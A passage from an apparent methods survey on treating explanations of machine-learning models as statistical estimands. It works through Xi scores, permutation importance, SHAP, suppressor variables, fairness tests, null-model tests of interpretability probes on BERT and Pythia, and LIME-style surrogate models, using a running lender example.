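Ghidini's example of an explanation with a convergence proof is the Xi method. Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*, developed it for classifiers. Ghidini (2023), in *The Xi Method*, covers regression, where the outcome is a number. For a label L, such as the lender's decision, and a feature X_j, the score is

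ξ_j = E[ ζ( p_L , p_{L|X_j} ) ]

Here p_L lists the overall probabilities of the labels, and p_{L|X_j} lists their probabilities among inputs with a given value of X_j. The function ζ measures how far apart the two lists are, and must be zero only when they are identical. One choice is the sum of the absolute differences.

The lender approves half of all applicants: three quarters of those with x₁ = +1 and one quarter of those with x₁ = −1. The sum of absolute differences is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 in both groups, so ξ₁ = 1/2. The score for x₂ is also 1/2. The score for x₃ is 0, because the lender approves half of the applicants whatever the value of x₃. Borgonovo and colleagues proved that the score is zero if and only if the feature and the label are statistically independent. This independence concerns the feature on its own, so x₃ can score zero even though reversing it changes the decision for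 half of all applicants, in a direction that depends on x₂.

The method needs only a table of features and labels, with no new queries to the model. The analyst can therefore compute the scores twice, once with the true labels and once with the model's predictions, and compare them.

For a feature with a few possible values, the analyst replaces the probabilities with frequencies. For a continuous feature, the analyst first cuts the range into K bins. As the number N of observations grows, the estimate converges to the score for that set of bins, and then to the true score as the bins become finer. N has to grow before the bins become finer so that every bin keeps enough observations for its frequencies to be reliable.

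Borgonovo and colleagues checked this on a case with known answers. Two features were uniform between 0 and 1, and the label was 1 when their sum was at least 1. The true score is 1/2 with absolute differences and 1/6 with squared differences. As the sample size grew from 100 to 100,000, the estimates approached these values and the bootstrap intervals narrowed. With N fixed at 10,000, any number of bins from 20 to 900 gave nearly the same answer. Estimates were too low with fewer bins and too high with more. A single bin always gives 0. With one observation per bin, every bin appears to determine the label completely, so the score with absolute differences comes out near 1.

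An ordinary bootstrap interval doesn't reveal this bias, because every resample uses the same bins. A standard remedy is to take twice the original estimate and subtract the bootstrap average. The formula printed in the paper has these two terms the other way round, presumably by mistake, which would push the estimate further in the direction of the bias. Scoring groups of features is even harder, because the observations are spread over more cells. With 10,000 observations and 25 bins per feature, each bin holds 400 observations for a single feature, but each cell holds only 16 for a pair.

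The team then applied the method to real data, training a random forest to predict the quality of 4,898 wines from eleven chemical measurements with 66% accuracy. Alcohol ranked first, and the rankings from the true labels and from the predictions had a correlation of 0.955. The bootstrap intervals from 2,500 resamples were narrow. For a neural network that classified images of clothing with 94% accuracy, the corresponding correlation was 0.997.

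The authors conclude that the models reproduced the statistical dependence in the data. That is reasonable, but unsurprising for the clothing images. When predictions match the labels 94% of the time, almost any statistic will have nearly the same value for both. The agreement also doesn't show which pixels the network uses. In the earlier example where x₃ always equals x₂, both features get the same Xi score, even for the model g, which doesn't contain x₃.

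### The training run

So far the model has been fixed. Now suppose the lender's formula is the true relationship between the features and the outcome, and a learning algorithm recovers all of it exactly except the coefficient of x₁, which it estimates as b. Across training samples, b averages 2, the correct value, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The score for x₁, based on squared changes in the output, is 2b². It is 4.5 for a model with b = 1.5 and 12.5 for one with b = 2.5. A million draws would give a tight interval around either number, but neither interval would contain 8, the score at the true coefficient of 2. Averaged over all possible training samples, the score is 2(4 + 0.25) = 8.5, so it is biased upward even though b is unbiased. For a feature with a true coefficient of 0 and the same spread in b, the score would average 0.5.

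Permutation importance based on squared error works better here. Its exact value for x₁ is 4b, which averages 8, and its exact value for a useless feature is 0 for any b. The value for x₁ still varies from one trained model to the next.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, built a general theory of this situation. They define the true partial dependence and the true permutation importance by applying the usual definitions to f(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome Y for inputs equal to x, instead of to a trained model f̂. The curve of a trained model is then an estimate of a fact about the data-generating process. Its mean squared error at a point x, averaged over training samples, splits into two parts:

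E[ (PD_f(x) − PD_f̂(x))² ] = (PD_f(x) − E[PD_f̂(x)])² + Var[PD_f̂(x)]

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which arises when the algorithm gets the relationship wrong on average, as a linear model does when the true relationship is curved. The second is the variance between training runs. Calculating the curve from a finite sample adds a further error, which Molnar and colleagues call Monte Carlo error. It comes from both random probing and the limited data available for the average.

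If the learning algorithm is unbiased at every input, its partial dependence curve is also unbiased, because the curve is an average of predictions. Permutation importance requires further conditions, and Molnar and colleagues prove that it is unbiased for squared error under conditional resampling.

### Intervals from refitted models

To measure the variance between training runs, Molnar and colleagues train the model m times on different samples and average the results. They call these averages the *learner-PD* and *learner-PFI*, and the versions for a single fixed model the *model-PD* and *model-PFI*. PFI stands for permutation feature importance. The estimated variance of the average is

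(1/m + c) × (variance of the m results)

If every refit uses fresh data, c = 0. Researchers usually resample one dataset, so the refitted models share data and resemble each other more than independent ones would. Nadeau and Bengio had proposed correcting for this by setting c to the number of test observations divided by the number of training observations. With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the data, c is about 0.58 and the interval is about three times as wide as with c = 0.

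Molnar and colleagues tested 95% intervals on simulated data from a linear and a nonlinear process. They used linear models, decision trees and random forests, with 100 or 1,000 observations, 15 refits and 10,000 repetitions. The table gives the share of intervals that contained their target, across all these settings.

| Data for the 15 refits | Partial dependence | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
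| Fresh data for each refit | 95% | 94–95% |
| One dataset resampled, no correction | 33–59% | 21–68% |
| One dataset resampled, with correction | 80–98% | 59–99% |

The uncorrected intervals are badly wrong, and the correction improves them a great deal but is still not reliable. Its formula assumes that the similarity between two refits depends only on how many observations they share, which Molnar and colleagues admit is usually false. More refits made the coverage worse, because 1/m keeps shrinking even though refitting adds no new information to the dataset. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits.

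The target in this table is the average result over training runs, not the true curve. Refitting measures how much an algorithm's answers vary, and the answers of a consistently wrong algorithm vary very little. An algorithm with a large bias can therefore reach 95% in the first row and still miss the true curve almost every time. The linear models did well in that row even on the nonlinear process.

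Ignoring the Monte Carlo error is just as harmful. In another simulation, where both the outcome and the model were linear, intervals that ignored it and reflected only the uncertainty of the coefficients contained the true curve 34% of the time with 200 observations. The refit-based intervals contained it 95% of the time.

In a dataset of 918 heart patients, cholesterol was among the most important features for a single random forest, but sex and a measurement from an exercise test ranked above it when importance was averaged over 15 refits. Only two features, the slope of an electrocardiogram segment and the type of chest pain, had intervals that excluded zero in either analysis.

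### The model or the process as the target

Ghidini views this variation differently, arguing that analysts should deal with uncertainty about the model when they define and train it, before they explain it. She also declines to fully endorse the idea that the data-generating process supplies the ground truth for explanations of a model. Yet her complaint about missing error bars also covers changes in the model and the training set.

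The disagreement is mostly about the estimand. Suppose the lender has deployed the model with b = 1.5. A regulator who asks how strongly this model responds to x₁ wants 4.5. Other models the lender might have trained are irrelevant to that question, so including their variation would make the interval too wide. A researcher who asks how x₁ is related to the outcome wants 8, so a narrow interval around 4.5 would give the researcher false confidence in the wrong value.

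Careful training reduces the researcher's problem but doesn't eliminate it. A model can predict well and still have a score that differs from the true one, and the interval has to account for that difference. Molnar and colleagues reserve the model-PD and model-PFI for questions about a fixed model.

The choice of target also limits which perturbations make sense. A model returns an output even for an applicant who cannot exist, but the true function f is undefined there because no outcome can be observed. When f is the target, free resampling may therefore leave the researcher without an estimand.

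### Correcting the model's errors

Held-out outcomes can sometimes correct bias that refitting cannot remove. Many learning algorithms shrink their coefficients to reduce variance. Suppose one of them learns b = 1.8 instead of 2. The plug-in estimate, which treats the trained model as the truth, is then 2 × 1.8² = 6.48 instead of 8. On new data the model's errors contain a leftover 0.2x₁, so the analyst can estimate the missing 0.2 by multiplying each error by x₁ and averaging. Near b = 1.8 the score changes by 4b = 7.2 for each unit of b, so the analyst adds 7.2 × 0.2 = 1.44 and gets 7.92. The correction leaves an error of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, which is proportional to the square of the mistake in b. The uncorrected error was roughly proportional to the mistake itself.

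Statisticians call this a *one-step correction*. It matters because the errors of flexible models shrink slowly as the sample size n grows. The width of a confidence interval shrinks like 1/√n, and if the model's errors shrink more slowly than that, the bias of the plug-in estimate eventually exceeds the interval's width. After the correction, the errors only need to shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4), because their squares then shrink faster than 1/√n.

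Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, apply the idea to the mean squared and mean absolute SHAP values. They construct intervals for these averages under the true regression function rather than under a fitted model. The plug-in estimate would need a model whose error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which even a correctly specified linear regression doesn't achieve. The mean absolute value is harder to handle because the absolute value function has no defined slope at zero, so they replace it with a smooth function that approaches it as the sample grows.

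Their version of SHAP uses free resampling and assumes that the resulting combinations of features can occur. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, treats the conditional version as a different estimand with its own uses. He measures how much a feature reduces the squared distance between the model's output and the output expected from the known features alone.

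Random probing causes bias as well as noise here. In the lender's model with nothing known, the expected output is 0 and the average squared distance from it is 9. An analyst who estimates the expected output from 20 random draws gets an average squared distance of 9 + 9/20 = 9.45, because squaring the distance also squares the error in the estimate. Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves, calculates the distance separately with each, and multiplies the two distances instead of squaring one, so the errors cancel on average.

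In a simulation with 500 observations and five features, Gnasso's 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of 100 runs, depending on the feature. With so few runs, a feature with exactly 95% coverage could easily have shown anything from 91% to 99%. The simulation drew the missing features from the correct family of distributions. With the wrong family, the intervals centre on a quantity other than the true importance. According to Gnasso, neither of two software packages that compute conditional Shapley importance, shapr and xplainfi, provides intervals with established coverage. The xplainfi developers left intervals out because their coverage had not been established.

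### When the true value is zero

People often use an interval to find out whether a feature matters at all, and normal intervals can fail at this. Suppose the true coefficient is 0 and the learned b has a normal error with known standard deviation s. The score is 2b², and the usual formula for its standard error gives 4|b|s. The resulting interval includes zero unless |b| exceeds 3.92s, which happens in fewer than one sample in 10,000. It should exclude zero in 5% of samples, so it is much too conservative and will miss small real effects. Subtracting the upward bias of 2s² causes the opposite problem. The interval then excludes zero in about 19% of samples, mostly because when b is close to 0 the interval is very short and lies entirely below zero.

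This happens because the score cannot be negative, so zero lies at the edge of its range. The slope of 2b² is 0 at b = 0, so the term that normally produces the bell curve disappears. Gnasso's theorem excludes this case by assuming a positive variance, although his intervals for the two useless features contained zero in 96% and 91% of runs.

*Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (Zhang and Gao, 2026) gives a procedure designed for it. Zhang and Gao study experiments in which researchers assign several factors at random and have the recorded data but no model to query. They measure a factor's importance as the variance of the change in outcome when the factor gets a fresh value, divided by twice the outcome's variance. For x₁ in the lender's model, this is 8/(2 × 9) = 4/9.

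The measure is zero only if changing the factor would not alter anybody's outcome. In that case, shuffling the factor's column should make no difference beyond chance. The researcher therefore shuffles the column many times, repeats the whole estimation each time, and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the real data do. With 999 shuffles and no such case, the p-value is 1/1,000. This test needs no normal approximation and is valid at any sample size, provided the factors are independent.

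If the test doesn't reject zero, the researcher reports zero alone, and otherwise reports the normal interval. Zhang and Gao show that this procedure covers a true zero at the stated rate, and any fixed positive value in large samples. In a small sample, the test may miss a weak effect, and reporting exactly zero is then wrong. Zhang and Gao note that reporting "zero or more" instead avoids this problem, though it gives the reader almost no information.

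Zhang and Gao applied the procedure to a survey experiment in which 1,396 Americans each judged five pairs of hypothetical immigrants with randomly chosen attributes. One person's ten ratings are not independent, so they treated the respondent as the unit and allowed any dependence within a respondent's answers. Language, job experience, job plans, earlier trips to the United States, education together with profession, and origin together with reason for applying all had importance significantly above zero, but gender did not. All the reported intervals for interactions between attributes included zero. The original experiment had ruled out some combinations of attributes, and a shuffle is exact only if it follows the same rules. Zhang and Gao did not have the full rules, so the validity of their p-values depends on how closely the shuffles matched the original assignment.

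## Checking an explanation against a known answer or a null model

When researchers know the true explanation, they can measure a program's error directly instead of relying on a confidence interval. Ghidini regards this as one of the main benefits of defining an explanation as an estimand. Researchers can simulate a case whose true explanation they have calculated, run the program on the simulated data, and compare the two answers. For the lender's model with eight equally likely inputs, the scores based on squared changes are 8, 10 and 8. A program that returns 7.6, 10.9 and 8.1 is off by at most 0.9. If its answers settle on values other than 8, 10 and 8 as the sample grows, the program either contains a mistake or estimates a different quantity.

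Simulations can check a significance test in the same way. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, proposed a test of whether a feature still helps prediction once the other features are known. He simulated features with effects of increasing size, starting from zero, and counted how often the test rejected the hypothesis of no effect. When the effect is zero, a test at the 5% level should reject in about 5% of simulations, and a higher share means too many false alarms. When the effect is larger, the share of rejections shows how well the test detects a real effect. This check needs simulated data because nobody knows which features in real data have an effect of exactly zero.

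### Does simulation replace human studies?

Ghidini goes further, writing that her approach "completely eradicates the need for human studies". She means studies in which people judge whether an explanation highlights the right features, and her case against those is strong, because people may reject a correct explanation that surprises them or accept an incorrect one that matches what they already believed. Haufe and colleagues still consider human judgement important, but insufficient by itself. They also think that simulations validate a method only partially, since no set of simulations covers every feature of real data. For example, a program that recovers the right scores for eight inputs may still fail on photographs.

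Other human studies test whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one. The distance between an estimate and its true value doesn't measure this, because a program could return exactly correct scores and leave a loan officer no better at spotting the model's mistakes. Right after making her claim, Ghidini acknowledges that one could also call an explanation good if it is useful, and that measuring usefulness may require people at some point. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also leaves studies of human understanding out of its statistical framework. Ghidini's claim therefore holds for checks of accuracy, and only where a simulation resembles the real case closely enough.

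Bordt and colleagues raise a different objection, comparing benchmarks to simulation studies in statistics, which help researchers learn how a method behaves but not what its output means. The mean and the median answer different questions, so it would make no sense to collect a set of representative income distributions to find out which scores better. In the lender's case, simulations can confirm that one program converges to 8, 10 and 8 and another to 2, 2 and 2, but they can't determine whether x₂ is the most important feature.

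### A feature that only cancels noise

Researchers sometimes disagree about the true answer even when they know everything about the data and the model. This happens with *suppressor variables*, features that have no statistical association with the outcome but improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, begin with an example that has two features. The outcome z is +1 or −1. The first feature measures the outcome with a disturbance η added, so x₁ = z + η, and the second feature records only the disturbance, so x₂ = η. The best model subtracts one from the other:

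f = x₁ − x₂ = z

For simplicity, suppose that η is also +1 or −1 with equal chance and independent of z. The four combinations of z and η are then equally likely.

| Outcome z | Disturbance η | x₁ | x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The feature x₁ alone isn't enough to predict the outcome z in the two cases where x₁ is 0, and x₂ alone doesn't help at all, because z is +1 half the time for either value of x₂. With both features, the model is always right.

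The measures from the earlier sections disagree about x₂.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, free resampling | 4 | 2 |
| Permutation importance, conditional resampling | 2 | 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, free sampling | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, conditional average | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Xi score, absolute differences | 1/2 | 0 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

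When z = +1 and η = −1, SHAP with free sampling gives x₁ a share of 0 and x₂ a share of 1. It therefore attributes a correct prediction entirely to x₂, the suppressor, which is unrelated to the outcome.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version, in which the two features contain correlated, normally distributed noise. Permutation importance, partial dependence, LIME, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP all gave the suppressor some weight. Four other measures gave it none, among them the covariance between a feature and the output, and a curve of the average output among inputs that share a feature value. Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to these measures' use of correlations in the data, but that can't be the whole reason, because conditional SHAP also uses them. The measures that return zero relate x₂ alone to the output or the outcome,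 whereas conditional SHAP also counts what x₂ adds once x₁ is known.

In one of their examples, the suppressor's weight in the best linear model is more than twice the informative feature's. But weights depend on units, and the suppressor in that example varies much less than the informative feature. After multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation, the informative feature has the larger value, though the suppressor's is still more than half as large.

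### Right about the model, wrong about the world

A positive score for x₂ correctly describes the model, because the formula contains −x₂ and changing x₂ alone changes the output. It is misleading as a description of the data-generating process, where x₂ alone does not predict the outcome and changing it would not affect the outcome. Haufe and colleagues add that even the phrase "using a feature" is doubtful here. The model subtracts x₂ to remove its influence, so the output equals z and is statistically independent of x₂ across the population.

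Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. A reading of 125 fits a healthy patient who ate 100 grams, and it equally fits a patient with diabetes who ate none. For a given reading, then, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and the Shapley values for C reflect this. A doctor should take the breakfast into account when interpreting the reading. But a reader who concludes that a large breakfast protects against diabetes has mistaken a fact about prediction for a fact about health.

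Their remedy changes how the Shapley value treats the other features. They calculate what would happen if someone set the glucose reading to its observed value from outside, instead of conditioning on that value. A reading set in this way carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so C gets a score of 0. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which observational data alone generally can't supply.

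The choice of target also decides which methods pass a benchmark. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defined importance as statistical dependence between a feature and the outcome, and found that many popular methods did poorly on simulated data with suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the approach to non-linear image problems, in which the positions of small shapes called tetrominoes determine the correct explanation. If importance means statistical dependence, the correct score for x₂ is 0. A common rival standard, *faithfulness*, counts a feature as important if removing it makes the predictions worse. Removing x₂ from f leaves only x₁ and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1. Faithfulness therefore requires a positive score for x₂, so no method can meet both standards on this example.

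Haufe and colleagues argue for statistical dependence because people usually want explanations in order to find faults in data, make discoveries or choose interventions, all of which concern the world. They propose as a minimum requirement that a method give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. This rule handles suppressors correctly but has a drawback when features interact. It would rule out any importance for x₃ in the lender's decision, for the same reason that its Xi score is 0.

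Martin and Haufe accept that association with single features is not enough. They give the example of an outcome equal to the product of two independent features. With values of −1 and +1, neither feature alone predicts the product, but together they determine it. (The paper prints the example with values of 0 and 1, for which each feature does help to predict the product.) *XAI-TRIS* allows for such cases by also counting features that the designers built into the outcome. Both the lender's model and the suppressor example include a feature that helps prediction only in combination with others. However, x₃ helps to determine the lender's decision, while the suppressor only disturbs a measurement. The designer of simulated data knows which kind of feature is present, but an analyst with real data may not.

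### Randomised networks as a comparison

Nobody can calculate the true explanation for a large trained network, because nobody fully knows what the network has learned. But researchers can easily build a comparison network that has learned nothing. In a well-known 2009 demonstration of a similar idea from neuroscience, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods that were standard at the time. According to the analysis, some regions of the salmon's brain predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

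*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. Several popular methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. One is the *probe*, a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence is positive or negative, researchers may conclude that the model has learned to represent sentiment. But a network with random weights still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with words like "terrible".

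The paper's remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher first chooses a null model, such as the same architecture with random weights, and a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe. They apply the method to the trained network and record T. Then they generate B null models, apply the same method to each from the beginning, including training a new probe, and record T each time. The p-value is

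p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If the trained network is another draw from the null models, its result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 results, so the chance that it comes first is 1/(B + 1). Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the trained network's own result. Without the 1 in the numerator, the p-value could be 0, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

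With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so twenty null models can give a result below 0.05 only if none of their results matches the trained network's. A single match raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095. With B = 100, up to four null results can match it and p still stays below 0.05. A small B still controls the false alarm rate but makes it easier to miss a real difference.

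A finding about the lender's model can beat guesswork and still fail this test. A probe that guesses x₁ from the lender's decision is right for six of the eight applicants (75%), compared with 50% for blind guessing. To make null models, we can assign the weights 2, 1 and 2 to the terms x₁, x₂ and x₂x₃ in random order and with random signs. A new probe for each null model is also right for 75% of applicants, because with these weights each decision is a majority vote among the three terms. Every null result equals the original one, so p = 1. The 75% comes from the form of the formula and doesn't depend on which term has which weight.

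Different null models test different things. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations contain any information about the property, and a random network can easily pass that test. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered. Randomising every layer except the first, which turns words into numbers, tests whether the later layers add anything. The paper also includes a random rotation of the activations, but this would be a poor choice for most linear probes because a probe can undo the rotation and reach the same accuracy. Rotation is better suited to claims about individual neurons.

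A small p-value shows that the trained network differs from the null models in T, but not that the proposed explanation is right, since other explanations may fit equally well.

### Three probing experiments

The paper applies the test to three properties, with 100 null models for each. It uses tenfold cross-validation, so every probe is tested on data left out of its training.

The sentiment experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews on IMDb. For each layer, a linear probe was trained to predict whether a sentence was positive or negative from the layer's activations, averaged over the sentence. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained model. But their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

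This result undermines the usual evidence that BERT represents sentiment, but it doesn't prove that BERT fails to represent it. Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, and the trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers. A larger sample or a harder task might reveal a difference.

The part-of-speech experiment also used BERT. The probes labeled each word in 500 sentences from a standard corpus as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier research had found. Every layer looked impressive compared with always guessing the most common label, but only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by much smaller margins.

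Random layers contain information about parts of speech. Words remain recognisable after passing through them, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word can usually name its part of speech. Comparing the trained layers with this null model separates information already in the input from whatever the trained layers add.

Testing every layer separately creates the same problem that produced the salmon's apparent brain activity, which came from running many tests. BERT has twelve layers after the first step, which turns words into numbers. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for twelve tests, requires a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, so no single layer could pass. A claim about one layer would need at least 240 null models under this correction.

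The last experiment concerns a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers gave place names to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe predicts. For the null models here, they kept the trained first layer and randomised the blocks after it.

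The probes reached an R² of about 0.45 on the first layer alone, before the model had combined any words. After the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the null results. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, but the random networks' results varied so little that even a small gain amounts to many standard deviations. Most of the location information the probe can recover was already in the first layer. The model learned this information in training, but it is closer to a set of associations with individual names than to a map that the model computes in later layers.

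### Testing a protected attribute

Ghidini also suggests using a hypothesis test to assess fairness. The null hypothesis is that a protected attribute, such as gender or age, has zero importance, and a small p-value is evidence that the model is unfair. She calls such tests naive and limited, and offers them as a starting point.

The test can pass a model that treats groups very differently. This happens in the earlier case where x₃ always equals x₂, if x₃ is the protected attribute. The model g = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2 doesn't contain x₃, so the importance of x₃ is exactly 0 under both free and conditional resampling. Yet g approves every applicant with x₃ = +1 and only half of those with x₃ = −1, because x₂ stands in for x₃.

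The test can also fail a model that gives both groups the same results. Suppose that x₁ in the suppressor example is an exam score that is one point too high for one group and one point too low for the other, and that x₂ records the group. The model f = x₁ − x₂ corrects the score and approves half of each group. The importance of x₂ is still 2 under free resampling and 1 under conditional resampling, so with enough data the test rejects. Haufe and colleagues make this point about hiring, where a model may give weight to a protected attribute to remove its influence. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about images, where a network may give weight to a watermark without having learned to use it as a shortcut to the answer.

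To account for sampling error, Ghidini would test whether the estimated quantity is zero using the estimator's approximate distribution in large samples, but the normal approximation fails when the true value is zero. A shuffling test like Zhang and Gao's is safer when its assumptions hold.

With free resampling, the test does show whether changing the recorded attribute alone would ever change the output, which matters where a law forbids any use of the attribute. For other questions about fairness, Bordt and colleagues recommend measuring fairness directly. They think people who already have a statistic that formalises the property they want to know about should use it instead of trying to infer the property from a general-purpose explanation.

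One direct measure is the gap between the groups' approval rates, which for g is 50 percentage points. This gap is also an estimand, so the statistical tools still apply. With 200 applicants from each group, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Someone still has to choose the measure, because the gap among all applicants can differ from the gap among those who would repay their loans. Bordt and colleagues think explanations can help afterwards, in finding out why a model is unfair. For g, the partial dependence curve for x₂ rises by 2, exactly the difference between the two groups' average outputs, so an analyst who wanted to close the gap would start with x₂.

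## Explanations as simpler models fitted to the black box

A surrogate model imitates all or part of a black box, whereas an importance score describes one aspect of it. Because a surrogate produces outputs, a reader can use it to predict the black box's output for a new input and then check the prediction.

### From extracted trees to LIME

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes Trepan, an algorithm that builds surrogates for neural networks. Trepan sends inputs to a trained network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that reproduces them. A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each branch ends in a prediction. In his doctoral thesis, Craven (1996) treated this as an ordinary learning task. The network's outputs serve as the correct labels, so the analyst can generate as many labelled examples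 as they like.

Craven and Shavlik reported that their trees were comprehensible and accurate, and had high *fidelity* to the networks. For a classifier, fidelity is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the surrogate g gives the same answer as the black box f. It is calculated like accuracy, but with the black box's answers in place of the true ones, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model that is often wrong.

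A tree with four endings matches all the lender's decisions, giving it a fidelity of 100%. It asks about x₃ first. If x₃ is yes, the lender approves exactly those applicants whose x₂ is yes; otherwise, it approves exactly those whose x₁ is yes. Many tree-growing programs would miss this tree because they choose each question by its immediate benefit. Asking about x₃ first brings no immediate benefit, as the lender approves half of the applicants whether x₃ is yes or no. Such a program would begin with x₁ or x₂ and need six endings to match all the decisions.

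Trepan and later surrogate methods follow the same procedure. The analyst chooses a class of readable models, a region of inputs on which the surrogate should match the black box, and a loss that measures the mismatch. Then they query the black box on inputs from that region, fit the surrogate to the outputs, and report its fidelity.

LIME applies the recipe to a small region around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of the output at x as

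ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

where "argmin" means the g that makes the expression smallest. G is the class of readable models, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses. The function π_x defines "near" by giving each input a weight that falls with its distance from x. For linear surrogates they use the loss

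L = Σ π_x(z) ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

where z is an altered version of x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of x it keeps. To explain a text classifier's output, LIME works as follows.

1. It represents the text by the words it contains, so that z′ has one entry per word.
2. It deletes random sets of words to produce altered texts.
3. It queries the black box on each altered text.
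4. It weights each answer by the altered text's closeness to the original.
5. It selects at most K words and fits a linear model to the weighted answers.

The fitted weights are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites many later variants, including versions for graphs, survival models and time series.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but for one post LIME gave large weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were about atheism. These counts come from the data, so they support LIME's explanation without depending on it.

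They also acknowledged that the chosen class of surrogates cannot capture some behaviour. For example, no list of patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A linear surrogate may also fit badly when the model is very nonlinear near x. They suggested estimating the fidelity on the altered samples and showing it to the user. However, fidelity measured on the samples used for fitting can be misleadingly high. A linear surrogate of the lender's model has a constant and three weights, so it can usually match the model exactly on any four different applicants, even if it is wrong about the other four. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, recommended holding out some queries for testing and knew of no implementation of LIME that did so.

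### The estimand of a surrogate

A fitted surrogate is an estimate too. Its estimand is the member of the class that would imitate the black box best if the analyst had unlimited queries:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ( f(X) − g(X) )² ]

where the average covers the chosen input distribution. Bordt and colleagues count both LIME and the error of the best approximation from a simpler class as statistics of a function. The surrogate view therefore fits inside the statistical definition, with the class, the region and the loss as parts of the estimand.

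For the lender's model with all eight inputs equally likely, let G contain the linear functions. The features are independent with mean zero, so the best weight on each is the average of that feature times f. The four outputs with x₃ = +1 (5, −1, 1 and −5) add up to 0, and so do the four with x₃ = −1, which makes the weight on x₃ zero. The same calculation gives 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and the best linear surrogate is

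g* = 2x₁ + x₂

The simpler model g* omits the term 2x₂x₃, which is always +2 or −2, so its mean squared error is 4. The variance of f is 9, so R² is 1 − 4/9 = 5/9. As a classifier, g* approves exactly the applicants with x₁ = +1. Its decisions match the lender's for six of the eight applicants, a fidelity of 75%.

An outsider who fits the linear surrogate to 100 random queries gets a weight on x₃ with a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2. The 95% interval is typically about 0 ± 0.4, and more queries narrow it around zero. The interval correctly describes the weight in the best linear surrogate, where the opposite effects of x₃ cancel out. It is not evidence that the model hardly uses x₃, whose importance score based on squared changes is 8, the same as for x₁.

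The exact tree above splits on x₃ first. Both surrogates are fitted to the same eight inputs, so whether x₃ appears at all depends on the class of permitted models.

The fitted linear surrogate's total error has two parts. The best linear function has a mean squared error of 4, which is the *residual risk*, the error that remains even for the best explanation of the permitted form. Random sampling of 100 queries adds about 0.16. A confidence interval reflects only the second part, and fidelity mostly reflects the first. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, give a formula for the residual risk of a linear surrogate without a constant:

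r = E[f(X)²] − E[f(X)X]ᵀ E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[f(X)X]

For the lender, the entries of E[f(X)X] are the weights 2, 1 and 0, and the formula gives 9 − (4 + 1 + 0) = 4.

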